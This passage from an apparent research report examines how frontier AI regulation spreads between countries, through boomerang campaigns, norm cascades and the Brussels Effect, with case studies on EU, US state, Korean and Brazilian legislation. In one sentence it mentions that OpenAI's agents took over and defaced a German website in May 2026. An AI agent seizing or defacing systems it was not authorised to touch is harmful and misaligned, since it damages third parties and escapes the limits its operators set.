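These groups already use most of Keck and Sikkink's tactics. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for companies are information politics, and Ressa's announcement was a highly visible example of symbolic politics. PauseAI tried accountability politics in August 2025 by organising a letter from 60 British parliamentarians. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul summit promises by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing full safety information. Google said it had kept its commitments. The letter targeted the company, and no law changed.

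There is no documented case in which a group blocked at home recruited a foreign government or international body that then influenced a domestic frontier AI bill. Unlike private diplomacy, a boomerang campaign is hard to keep secret, and campaign groups have strong reasons to tell their supporters and donors about a success, so the lack of such reports is fairly good evidence that there hasn't been one.

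The cases closest to the boomerang pattern depart from it at different steps. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the largest models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules in the EU AI Act. ControlAI campaigned against the idea, and the binding rules survived. But ControlAI lobbied the Europeans directly. The European Parliament had also already voted for rules on such models in June 2023, and its refusal to give way is enough to explain the result.

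California's SB 1047 had strong local backers, and its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The boomerang pattern would predict an appeal abroad after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Instead, its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, went back to the same legislature, and Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53 a year after the veto.

European digital rights groups have worked mostly on other parts of the AI Act, such as biometric surveillance and policing. In November 2025 they were among 127 organisations that urged the European Commission not to weaken the EU's digital laws. These were mostly European organisations appealing to European institutions. The AI Omnibus became law the following summer.

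The Global Call has a weak international target. The UN General Assembly can only make recommendations, and two days after the launch a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. No government had announced a red lines agreement by early December 2026. On Keck and Sikkink's scale, the AI campaigns have put the issue on the agenda and influenced what some governments and companies say, but they have not changed policy by this route. It may be too early to expect that, although it took only about three years to get inspectors into Argentina and four to stop the Polonoroeste loans.

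### Why no boomerang has come back

The simplest explanation is that campaigners had a better option than asking foreign allies to press Washington. An American group that gets nowhere in Congress can turn to the legislatures of California, New York or Illinois, all of which have now passed frontier AI laws. A group can also try to bind American developers without changing American law, by working on the EU's rules, which apply to the same companies.

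The boomerang pattern doesn't explain what happened in Britain, where the government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not enacted a law by December 2026. It doesn't explain China either, because the pattern starts with independent domestic campaigners, who have little room to organise there.

A second explanation is that frontier AI laws mostly address future harms, so there are no bereaved relatives to testify about them and no short causal chain to a culprit. The German website that OpenAI's agents took over in May 2026 is a partial exception, with a foreign victim and a named company, but a defaced website is a far less serious harm than a son's disappearance. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot, campaigned for SB 243, a Californian law on such products that Newsom signed in October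 2025. Her route to that law was entirely domestic, though, which suggests that having victims helps to pass laws but doesn't make campaigners more likely to go abroad.

The most convincing explanation for the United States is that foreign allies have little leverage over it. In both the Argentina and Polonoroeste campaigns, the decisive ally was in Washington, where Congress could stop military aid to the junta and refuse money to the World Bank, which was lending to Brazil. Campaigners trying to change American law need an ally with similar power over Congress, but no foreign government supplies the United States with aid or development loans. Foreign governments could restrict access to their markets or retaliate over trade, but that would cost them a great deal, and no campaign group has persuaded one to do it over an AI bill.

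Smaller countries are more exposed to pressure, but most of them host no leading developer, so changing their laws would matter less. Britain is an exception because it is home to much of Google DeepMind, depends heavily on trade, and has an organised campaign with support in Parliament. But ControlAI, the group behind that campaign, lacks a powerful foreign ally that wants a stricter British law. The United States, which has more leverage over Britain than any other foreign government, wants the opposite. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed their AI bill to align with the Trump administration.

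## How a standard spreads from state to state (the norm cascade)

A government can also change its law because most comparable governments already have, even if none of them could punish it for refusing. Political scientists say such a government is following a norm, meaning a shared standard of how a state ought to behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual account of how norms spread.

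States can break norms, so their conduct alone is a poor guide to whether a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink look instead for governments that feel obliged to justify their actions. In the 1990s, for example, the United States gave reasons for keeping landmines in South Korea. It probably would not have done so if nobody had objected to mines.

### Three stages

1. Emergence. Campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for the rule that armies must spare medics and the wounded.
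2. Cascade. Once enough states have adopted the standard, others follow quickly, often without much demand from their own citizens. Their leaders want to look legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. Diplomats and campaigners encourage them with praise and criticism, so this stage usually involves deliberate pressure.
3. Internalisation. Governments follow the standard by habit, and hardly anyone debates it.

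The tipping point lies between the first two stages. Finnemore and Sikkink's clearest example is women's suffrage. The first American women's rights convention met in 1848, but by 1930 only twenty countries let women vote, all after strong pressure from domestic movements. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some of them without such pressure. Foreign example may not explain all of these later changes, since France, Italy and Japan were rebuilding their political systems after the Second World War anyway.

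Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively hypothesize that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm, and they acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it. Their two main examples, women's suffrage and landmines, are both successes, so they provide little evidence of how often a norm reaches a third of states and then stops spreading. Finnemore and Sikkink also allow that a norm may apply only to some group, such as liberal or European states, in which case the threshold is a third of that group.

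Some states matter more than others to the spread of a norm. A state can be critical because its refusal would defeat the norm's purpose, as when it makes the weapon the norm would ban. A state can also be critical because others admire it, as many African governments admired South Africa under Nelson Mandela.

### A model with ten states

The spread of a standard can depend heavily on a single government, as a small model based on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of crowd behaviour shows. Suppose that each of ten states will adopt a standard once a certain number of others have. State A needs no earlier adopters, B needs one, C needs two, and so on up to J, which needs nine. A adopts first, which is enough for B, then C follows, and so on until all ten have adopted.

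Now suppose that D needs five earlier adopters instead of three.

| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Final number of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adopters needed, original | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Earlier adopters needed, D changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

A, B and C adopt as before, but D now holds back. E, the next most willing, needs four adopters and sees only three. Adoption stops there, even though nine of the ten governments have the same views as before and the average number of adopters a government needs has risen only from 4.5 to 4.7.

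D's refusal matters because of its place in the sequence. If J had refused outright, the other nine would still have adopted. The sequence also affects where outside pressure is worth applying. Suppose a powerful country forces J to join the three adopters. That makes four, which is enough for E. D and F follow at five, and then the rest. Pressure on J alone leads to seven adoptions, including J's own. If the powerful country had forced E instead, adoption would have stopped at four, because every remaining state needs at least five.

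A cascade can also reverse. Suppose all ten states have adopted the standard and A then repeals its law. If each remaining state needs as many others to stay as it needed to join, State J leaves too, because it now has eight others instead of nine. State I then has seven instead of eight and also leaves, and so on until no state is left. Internalisation protects a norm from this, because governments that follow a rule by habit no longer base their decision on how many others do.

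The model is too simple to forecast anything. Nobody can observe a government's threshold before it acts, and real governments give some states more weight than others.

### Landmines

Belgium banned anti-personnel landmines by law in 1995. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of all states, supported a worldwide ban. That December 124 states signed the Ottawa treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink write that these states ratified it, but the treaty had only just opened for signature, and signing alone does not change a country's law.

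Ratification did change laws, because the treaty obliges its members to prevent and punish violations, including through criminal penalties. Britain passed its Landmines Act in July 1998 and ratified the treaty the same month. The treaty explains the content and timing of that Act well, but it is less clear that foreign opinion explains Britain's decision to join. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the support of Britain and France, both producers of mines, helped to set off the cascade in mid-1997. Both countries had just elected new governments, and the British Labour Party had promised action against landmines in its manifesto, so domestic change in two critical states may have started the international cascade.

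The United States, Russia, China and India refused to join the mine ban treaty, and it spread without them. Some scholars argue that opposition from great powers can help, because smaller states can then win credit for leading. It also mattered that a ban could do a great deal of good without American participation, since mines mostly injure people in the countries where soldiers lay them.

The ban has since lost some support. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, decided to withdraw from the treaty, but more than 150 states remain members.

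### Climate laws

*Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?* (Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins, 2015) provides the best statistical evidence on climate laws. It covers 419 laws that 63 countries passed between 1990 and 2012, using about 1,400 country-years of data. It estimates how the number of laws a country passed in a year varied with three international factors, controlling for national wealth, the business cycle, the strength of democracy and other domestic conditions.

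| International factor | Estimated effect (standard error) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laws already passed in other countries | 0.159 (0.061) | More laws abroad, more laws at home |
| Hosting the annual UN climate summit | 0.680 (0.237) | About twice as many laws, in the summit year and the two years after it |
| The four years after the Kyoto Protocol | −5.601 (3.250) | Fewer laws, but only weakly significant |

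The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so 0.680 means about 1.97 times as many expected laws. The 95% range is wide, from about 1.2 to 3.1 times. The average country passed 0.29 laws a year, so doubling that rate for three years adds slightly less than one law.

Countries may have volunteered to host climate summits because they already had laws on the way. To check for this, Fankhauser and colleagues looked at the two years before each summit and found no significant rise in lawmaking. Japan passed a climate law in 1998, the year after it hosted the Kyoto conference, and Mexico passed one in 2012, two years after hosting in Cancún.

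The effect of other countries' laws is the result closest to a norm cascade, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The model subtracts whatever affected every country in a given year. Within a year, the number of laws passed "elsewhere" differs between countries only because each country's own laws are left out of its count. If the 63 countries had passed 200 laws between them, a country with ten would score 190 and a country with none would score 200. The estimate may therefore be partly due to countries with few climate laws having more left to pass. Fankhauser and colleagues were concerned about a general upward trend, and their result held when they allowed each country its own trend, but that check does not resolve this problem.

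The Kyoto estimate has a similar problem, because the Kyoto variable has the same value for every country in a given year. Taken literally, the estimate implies that climate laws almost disappeared after 1997, when their number was rising. A simpler comparison, between industrialised countries and the rest, is more informative. From 2002 to 2005 the industrialised countries, most of which had binding targets under Kyoto, passed 0.43 laws per country per year, against 0.24 elsewhere. From 2006 to 2009 the rates were 0.87 and 0.50. The gap had closed by 2010–12. Richer countries might have legislated faster without a treaty, but the timing fits the idea that binding obligations mattered more than general expectations.

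Even a sound estimate would not separate the effect of pressure from that of learning, as Fankhauser and colleagues acknowledge. They also counted laws without judging their strength, and their database leaves out repeals such as Australia's in 2014, so it can't detect a norm losing support. Domestic politics clearly mattered too. Their companion paper, *The political economy of passing climate change legislation* (2015), found that countries with a broad "flagship" climate law and a strong executive passed more laws, and that democracies passed fewer just before an election.

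### What a treaty does inside a country

Beth Simmons, who co-wrote the study of trafficking laws, explained in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) why a treaty with weak international enforcement can still change domestic law. Foreign governments seldom punish a state for breaking a human rights treaty, because they have little to gain. But the state's own citizens can use the treaty in three ways.

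Ratifying a treaty can force an issue onto the agenda, because ministers have to decide whether existing law complies. Japan signed the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1980, passed an equal employment law in May 1985 and ratified the convention the next month. Citizens can also rely on a treaty in court if judges are willing to apply it. And a treaty can help campaigners recruit supporters, because their government has accepted the principle they are arguing for.

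Simmons found that treaties had the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor secure autocracies. People in stable democracies often had the rights already, and people in autocracies could not safely organise to demand them. In the norm cascade model, Finnemore and Sikkink expect domestic pressure to matter less after the tipping point, whereas Simmons thinks a treaty is unlikely to achieve much unless people in the country use it. Citizens can also cite a declaration that no state has to ratify, but it creates no obligation that courts can enforce.

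### The AI texts, 2019 to 2026

Governments have accepted a series of international texts on AI, but few deal mainly with frontier models and most require very little.

| Text | Who accepted it | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | 42 countries at adoption | Promote trustworthy AI; no legal duty |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Recognise serious risks from frontier AI and cooperate on them; no legal duty |
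| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Publish safety frameworks; hold back models whose risks they cannot keep within limits they have set |
| Council of Europe AI convention, opened September 2024 | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU has ratified | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law; binding once in force |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Support inclusive and sustainable AI; no legal duty |
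| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | Follow voluntary principles |

The Bletchley Declaration, the first of the summit texts, recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and both the United States and China accepted it. The Seoul commitments were far more specific, and Finnemore and Sikkink would expect that to help, since clear standards tend to spread better than vague ones. But the signatories were companies. CSIS thinks the text was probably negotiated with those firms in the weeks before the summit, and it counts the commitments among the lightest of the nine approaches it compared. The commitments work as a norm among developers. When British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them in 2025, Google replied that it had kept its word, which suggests it accepted that the standard applied.

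The two governments that refused to sign the Paris summit statement had almost opposite complaints. Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government objected that the statement was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security. A stronger statement might have won over Britain but would have pushed the United States further away.

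A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The number of countries supporting the summit texts had tripled since Bletchley to 86, which is 45% of the UN's members and well past a third. But according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Washington could sign it without changing anything, so its signature is almost no evidence of whether the United States accepts limits on frontier AI.

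The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, has produced the only binding treaty among these texts. In late October 2026, more than two years after the treaty opened for signature, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed the EU as the only party to have ratified it. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) reports that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU's doesn't count towards those three because it is not a member. The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications and got them in under ten months. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest treating a treaty's entry into force as a rough sign that a norm has reached critical mass, and by that measure the AI convention is a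 long way off.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The meeting produced a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Delegates heard from the UN's new scientific panel, which warned in its first report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities (IISD, 2026). Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes concern at the meeting that regions were drifting apart in how they govern AI. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. The UN has not asked governments to adopt any particular rule on frontier models.

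The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley, where governments commissioned a review of the science. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries oversees it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It recommends no policies, so it can influence a law only by changing what legislators believe about the risks.

### Traces in legislation

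The clearest trace of these texts in a frontier AI law is in recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which explains what legislators meant by systemic risk. It lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. One of them, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. Several others, including the risk that models will copy themselves, closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies published two days before the Bletchley summit. EU negotiators reached their deal on the Act five weeks later.

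So international texts shaped how the EU described the risks, but they probably did not cause the duties, which the European Parliament had backed months earlier. A recital guides interpretation but imposes no duty. The EU had also accepted the Bletchley Declaration and taken part in the G7 process, so it was drawing partly on texts it had supported.

The EU's AI Act came before the Council of Europe convention. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the Act, which was already in force. The convention has had more influence in Switzerland, where the government decided in February 2025 to ratify it and ordered a draft of the legal changes this would require. This is an example of Simmons's agenda route. The planned changes concern matters such as transparency and discrimination, but would not amount to a frontier AI law.

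The Seoul commitments came close to becoming law in Britain. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a coming bill would make developers' voluntary agreements binding, but the bill has not appeared. In California, SB 53 overlaps with the Seoul commitments, and the legislature's findings describe safety frameworks as a best practice that industry had already adopted. The findings also cite a state-commissioned expert report that drew on the International AI Safety Report to describe the risks. This foreign influence was real but indirect, and the legislature also had its own reasons to act.

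Hosting a summit seems to have had less effect on AI laws than Fankhauser and colleagues found it had on climate laws. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each held an AI summit, and only South Korea then passed a frontier AI law of its own, seven months after the Seoul meeting. But a more general AI bill had already cleared a South Korean parliamentary subcommittee in February 2023, before any of the summits. The Korean government advertised the new law as the world's second of its kind, after the EU's, which suggests it wanted credit for leading. India's government concluded in November 2025, shortly before its summit, that the country did not need a separate AI law.

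### How far the AI standards have got

A government can sign the summit declarations without doing anything differently, and it would be hard to say what would violate most of them. The Paris and New Delhi texts are also weaker on severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration, so the growing number of signatories does not mean that support for regulating frontier AI has grown.

The requirement to publish a safety framework is a better candidate for a norm because it is specific and CSIS sees an emerging consensus around it. Five jurisdictions have passed frontier AI laws, though South Korea's requires risk management without a published framework. South Korea and the 27 EU members make up 28 of the UN's 193 members, so about 15% have a national or EU-wide frontier AI law. That is less than half of Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, and 27 of the 28 are counted because of a single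 EU law. In terms of the ten-state model, the most willing governments have passed laws, but Britain, the next in line, has held back.

None of the five adopted its law simply because others had. Each had its own reasons and supporters at home, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect before a tipping point. All three laws passed since South Korea's are from American states. The norm has therefore stalled in its emergence stage between countries, though it is still spreading within the United States.

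Adoption by a third of all states may be the wrong target in any case. Besides the United States and China, 163 countries have no frontier AI law. If they all passed one, those laws would still apply to American and Chinese developers only when they did business there. The United States and China are critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's strict sense, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Neither has a national frontier AI law. The landmine campaign could go ahead without the great powers, but a norm on frontier AI needs at least one of them.

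## Market access and copied statutes (the Brussels Effect)

A standard for frontier AI may not need the consent of the US or Chinese government if American and Chinese developers want customers in a place with strict rules. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through the pull of its market. In the de facto version, a firm that has to follow EU rules in Europe follows them everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper than two. In the de jure version, a legislature outside the EU passes a similar law.

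Much of this influence involves no pressure, but some of it is deliberate. Siegmann and Anderljung note in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called in 2019 for an AI version of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The EU can also promote its text in international negotiations, or make trade benefits depend on adopting it.

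### Would a frontier developer follow EU rules everywhere?

Bradford's theory has five conditions for the de facto route. The market must be too valuable for firms to give up, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules. The rules must be strict enough that a firm meeting them will usually satisfy other countries too. Firms must be unable to escape the rules by moving. Finally, making one version for Europe and another for everyone else must be costly.

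The EU easily meets the first condition when it comes to whole companies. It has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and no leading American developer has left. But a firm can stay in the market and still withhold a particular model. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next Llama models, which could process images as well as text, in the EU because the rules there were unpredictable. Its 2025 licence for Llama 4 still excluded companies based in the EU. When a developer withholds a model from the EU, the EU's rules on that model don't protect anyone, in Europe or elsewhere.

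Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. Almada notes that the European Commission has hired legal and technical experts for its AI Office. But the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months, so the new staff have had little chance to show what they can do.

The EU's rules are no longer the strictest on every point. Their low computing threshold brings more models under the heaviest duties, but Illinois requires a yearly audit, so a developer that complies with EU law will not automatically comply with Illinois law. The EU has also loosened parts of its AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which makes the Act a less demanding standard for the rest of the world.

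The fourth condition holds best. A bank can move its trading desk to a country with lighter rules, but an AI developer's European customers stay in Europe wherever the developer is based. The AI Act also applies to firms based anywhere if people in the EU use what their systems produce, so a developer cannot avoid it just by moving its head office.

The outcome depends mostly on the fifth condition. Siegmann and Anderljung call it "early forking" when a developer changes a fundamental feature of a product early in its development and then has to maintain two lines of technology. For a frontier model, that could mean training it twice. Anthropic told visiting Brazilian legislators in September 2025 that training cost $1 billion in computing alone that year and would cost $5 billion in 2026, according to a cable from Brazil's consulate in San Francisco (Consbras São Francisco, 2025). No developer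 would pay that twice to avoid a European test, so duties that apply to the model itself, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities or protecting it from theft, should benefit people in other countries too.

When a duty applies to the finished service, a developer can easily comply in one region only. It can add a filter, remove a feature or delay a launch just for European accounts. During the same trip, Apple told the legislators that it had no European launch date for live translation in its AirPods, because of EU rules on opening its devices to competitors. The US directive of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models suggests that developers can separate customers very finely when they have to.

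Even if a developer tests its models to the same standard worldwide, the EU may not be the reason. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, before the EU adopted its AI Act. A developer's current practices could come from European law, Californian law or its own earlier policy. To credit the EU, a researcher would need to find a practice that changed worldwide after the EU required it and that the firm had not already promised.

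### What company disclosures show

The largest dataset on the de facto route comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the AI disclosures of 2,973 companies worldwide and published its findings in July 2026. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies that cited the AI Act were headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation called this a Brussels Effect that was visible but not yet broad.

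Only 13% of the 2,973 companies had any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. That is about 205 companies, of which about 96 (the 47%) were outside the EU, including about 34 American ones. Those 96 were 3% of the whole sample. The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the companies were outside the EU. If well over half were, companies outside the EU were less likely than European ones to cite the Act.

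A citation does not prove that a firm applies the Act outside Europe, which is what the de facto route requires. Hajdari says the non-European firms have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also explains that it binds any organisation whose AI is used in the EU. A Californian software company with German customers may cite the Act because it has to obey it in Germany. A citation also does not prove that a firm has changed its conduct. Worldwide, only 12.4% of the companies required a human to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

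Frontier developers are a tiny part of this sample. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's Code of Practice to keep access to the European market. That supports the first of Bradford's conditions, but a firm can follow the Code in Europe and act differently elsewhere.

### The GDPR as a benchmark

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is the usual example of a European law that other countries copied. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar, counted 120 countries with a data privacy law in early 2017 and 162 in early 2023. The GDPR cannot explain all 42 additions, since privacy laws were already spreading, often modeled on a 1995 EU directive. Still, many newer laws closely resemble the GDPR. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* lists India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa among the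 countries with GDPR-style rules. ITIF, a Washington think tank funded in part by technology companies, opposes the copying.

Countries had a practical reason to follow the GDPR. The European Commission can issue an "adequacy decision", which recognises that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does and lets data flow there freely. ITIF cites a study which found that digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries with such decisions. Japan agreed to extra rules for European data to get its decision. This is much closer to pressure than to imitation, because the EU sets conditions and withholds a benefit until the other country meets them.

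The EU has seldom given this reward, an adequacy decision, to poorer countries. ITIF counted sixteen decisions, and only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, went to countries in the Global South. The Commission proposed one for Brazil in September 2025, seven years after Brazil passed its data protection law.

Enforcement has also lagged behind the statutes, so counting statutes overstates how far the EU's practice has spread. Indonesia passed a data protection law in 2022, and its president was supposed to set up an enforcement authority by 2024. The authority still did not exist in April 2026, according to *How the US government used tariff deals to weaken Big Tech regulation* (2026), an investigation by the Brazilian news organisation Agência Pública. India passed its law in 2023, but most of its duties will not bind companies until May 2027.

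The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions. An American or Brazilian developer has to meet the Act's requirements to sell in Europe whether or not its own country has copied them. One of the strongest reasons governments had for following the GDPR therefore does not apply to the AI Act.

### The forecast and the record

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. They tentatively concluded that both routes were likely for parts of the AI Act. They also wrote that the effect might extend to "foundation models", their term for general-purpose models on which others build products, and that the EU might add specific rules for these models, which it later did.

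"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" (2022) predicted that other countries would copy the EU's AI Act through four channels. Governments might admire the text and use it as a blueprint. The EU might spread its approach through international bodies. Firms already following EU rules might want similar rules at home, since these would add little to their costs. Or the EU might make trade benefits conditional on copying the Act.

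The blueprint channel has produced a few laws, but the other three have produced little. The EU has taken its approach to the Council of Europe, but the resulting convention still lacks the ratifications it needs. Firms that comply with the Act have not campaigned visibly for copies of it. The EU has made little use of trade conditions for AI rules, except with Norway, which is adopting the Act because European Economic Area membership commits it to most single-market law. Trade conditions have mostly worked in the opposite direction. By the end of 2025 the United States had put digital trade clauses into deals or frameworks with at least ten countries, according to Agência Pública.

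Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, because it had borrowed from European laws before. Almada, however, finds that China has largely followed its own path. In the United States, Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that American lawyers describe as influenced by the EU.

CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, found few copies of the EU's AI Act in 2025. Peru had two AI laws that resembled the EU's approach and seventeen further bills, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand had chosen lighter rules, and South Korea's law used the EU's risk terms without its heavy checks before launch. CEPA attributes the small number of copies partly to the Act's complexity, since it combines product safety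 audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. The Act also imposes costs on firms before they release anything, at a time when many governments see more benefit than danger in AI.

CEPA's count is now out of date in both directions.

| Country | What it borrowed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Banned and high-risk uses of AI | Law passed July 2023; a decree of September 2025 supplied the details |
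| Vietnam | High, medium and low risk levels | Law passed December 2025; in force since 1 March 2026 |
| Brazil | Excessive-risk and high-risk systems | Senate passed the bill in December 2024; the Chamber of Deputies has not voted |
| Canada | Special duties for "high-impact" systems | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |

Canada's government has not revived the bill. Its first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that he would emphasize economic benefits more and regulation less. Vietnam, by contrast, passed its AI law less than two months after agreeing to a framework for a trade deal with the United States in October 2025. The framework promised to "finalize commitments on digital trade", but this wording was so loose that Vietnam could pass the law without clearly breaking the promise.

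### Brazil's bill

Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, is the best test of the Brussels Effect on AI legislation. Brazil is a large democracy with a GDPR-style privacy law, and its legislators have encountered both the EU's example and American objections.

Brazil's AI bill shows clear European influence. After preparatory work by a commission of legal experts, the president of the Senate introduced the bill in May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its own AI Act. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) describes the bill as modelled on the EU's Act. Both sort AI systems by risk and put the heaviest duties on the riskiest permitted uses. The OECD, which tracks national AI policies, also names the Act as an inspiration, along with concern for Brazil's technological sovereignty.

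The bill's drafters adapted the model and, Almada observes, sought to strengthen its protection of fundamental rights. According to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), the bill would also make AI developers pay the owners of the works they use. The EU's Act only requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. As far as anyone has reported, the EU did not demand any of this from Brazil, so it influenced the bill by example rather than pressure.

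Domestic opposition to the bill came early. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing Brazilian news outlet, reported that a Senate committee's attempt to vote on the bill failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, and resistance from the right. The committee extended its deadline five times and accepted 85 amendments. CEPA judged that industry had weakened some provisions on high-risk systems. The full Senate then passed the bill unanimously on 10 December 2024, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), an update from the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire.

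American pressure became visible in February 2025, when the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked the US trade representative to act against foreign digital rules. The CCIA listed Brazil's AI bill among its priorities. In July the trade representative opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil that covered digital trade among other subjects.

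The Chamber of Deputies was meanwhile working on the bill. Its special committee on AI held twelve public hearings between May and September 2025, which the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has summarised. In September, the committee's chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the text, joined the trip to California. The delegation, which belonged to a parliamentary group that favours free markets, met Sam Altman of OpenAI and staff from Anthropic, Apple, Nvidia and others.

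Some American firms accepted or supported AI regulation in these meetings. According to the consulate's cable, Apple had no objection to the AI bill, but it objected to a separate Brazilian bill on digital platforms and warned against copying the European model too literally in it. Anthropic suggested that Brazil focus on gaps that no existing regulator covered, and supported compulsory red teaming (testing in which people try to make a model misbehave) before frontier models go on sale. The consul-general commented that OpenAI already had similar internal policies, and thought that writing such duties into Brazilian law would neither keep these companies out of Brazil nor harm local startups building on their models.

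After that the bill stalled. In December 2025 the government sent Congress a companion bill that would make the data protection authority the main AI regulator, with power to issue rules on incident reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance*. The president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, agreed with Ribeiro on a final report for 19 May 2026 and a vote on 27 May, but neither happened. In June Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing the report and the Chamber had to reach an understanding with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). TozziniFreire blames political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the October elections. The bill was still before the Chamber in early November. Another law firm, Barbieri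 Advogados, had said in *Brazil's AI Act* that it expected the bill to slip to 2027 if deputies did not approve it before the elections.

Campaigners think Washington helped to stop Brazil's AI bill. Alexandre Gonzales of the Rights on the Network Coalition told Agência Pública that American pressure had weighed on the bill, and that it and two other digital bills were changed or delayed after the tariffs. A separate case suggests that such pressure can reach Brazil's Congress. At the request of technology lobbyists, the US embassy sent an official to the Senate to argue against the bill on streaming services, and the Senate did not vote on it. CCIA replied that the link between tariff talks and the timing of digital laws varies by country and cannot always be established.

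Most of the other evidence favours a domestic explanation. The Senate repeatedly delayed the bill before Trump returned to office, so it was slow even without tariffs. In 2025 Brazil passed a law to protect children online, which CCIA also objects to. If fear of Washington had been decisive, that law should have stalled too. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil's Acts, Policies, and Practices* notes that American officials had complained for years that Brazil's GDPR-style privacy law was a trade barrier, but Brazil kept the law.

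The official American case did not focus on the AI bill either. In a letter of 1 July, *Brazil Section 301 USTR Approved* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed Brazil's AI legislation among matters "beyond the scope of this investigation" but asked the U.S. government to raise it in talks anyway. Two weeks later the trade representative imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. The announcement (USTR, 2026) gave six grounds, including digital trade and illegal deforestation, but did not mention the bill. Trade threats can make legislators cautious about a bill even without mentioning it, so American pressure may have lengthened the delay. But lobbying within Brazil, the dispute over copyright and the elections are enough to explain the delay, and there is no good evidence that American pressure caused it.

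### Who pays for a copied law

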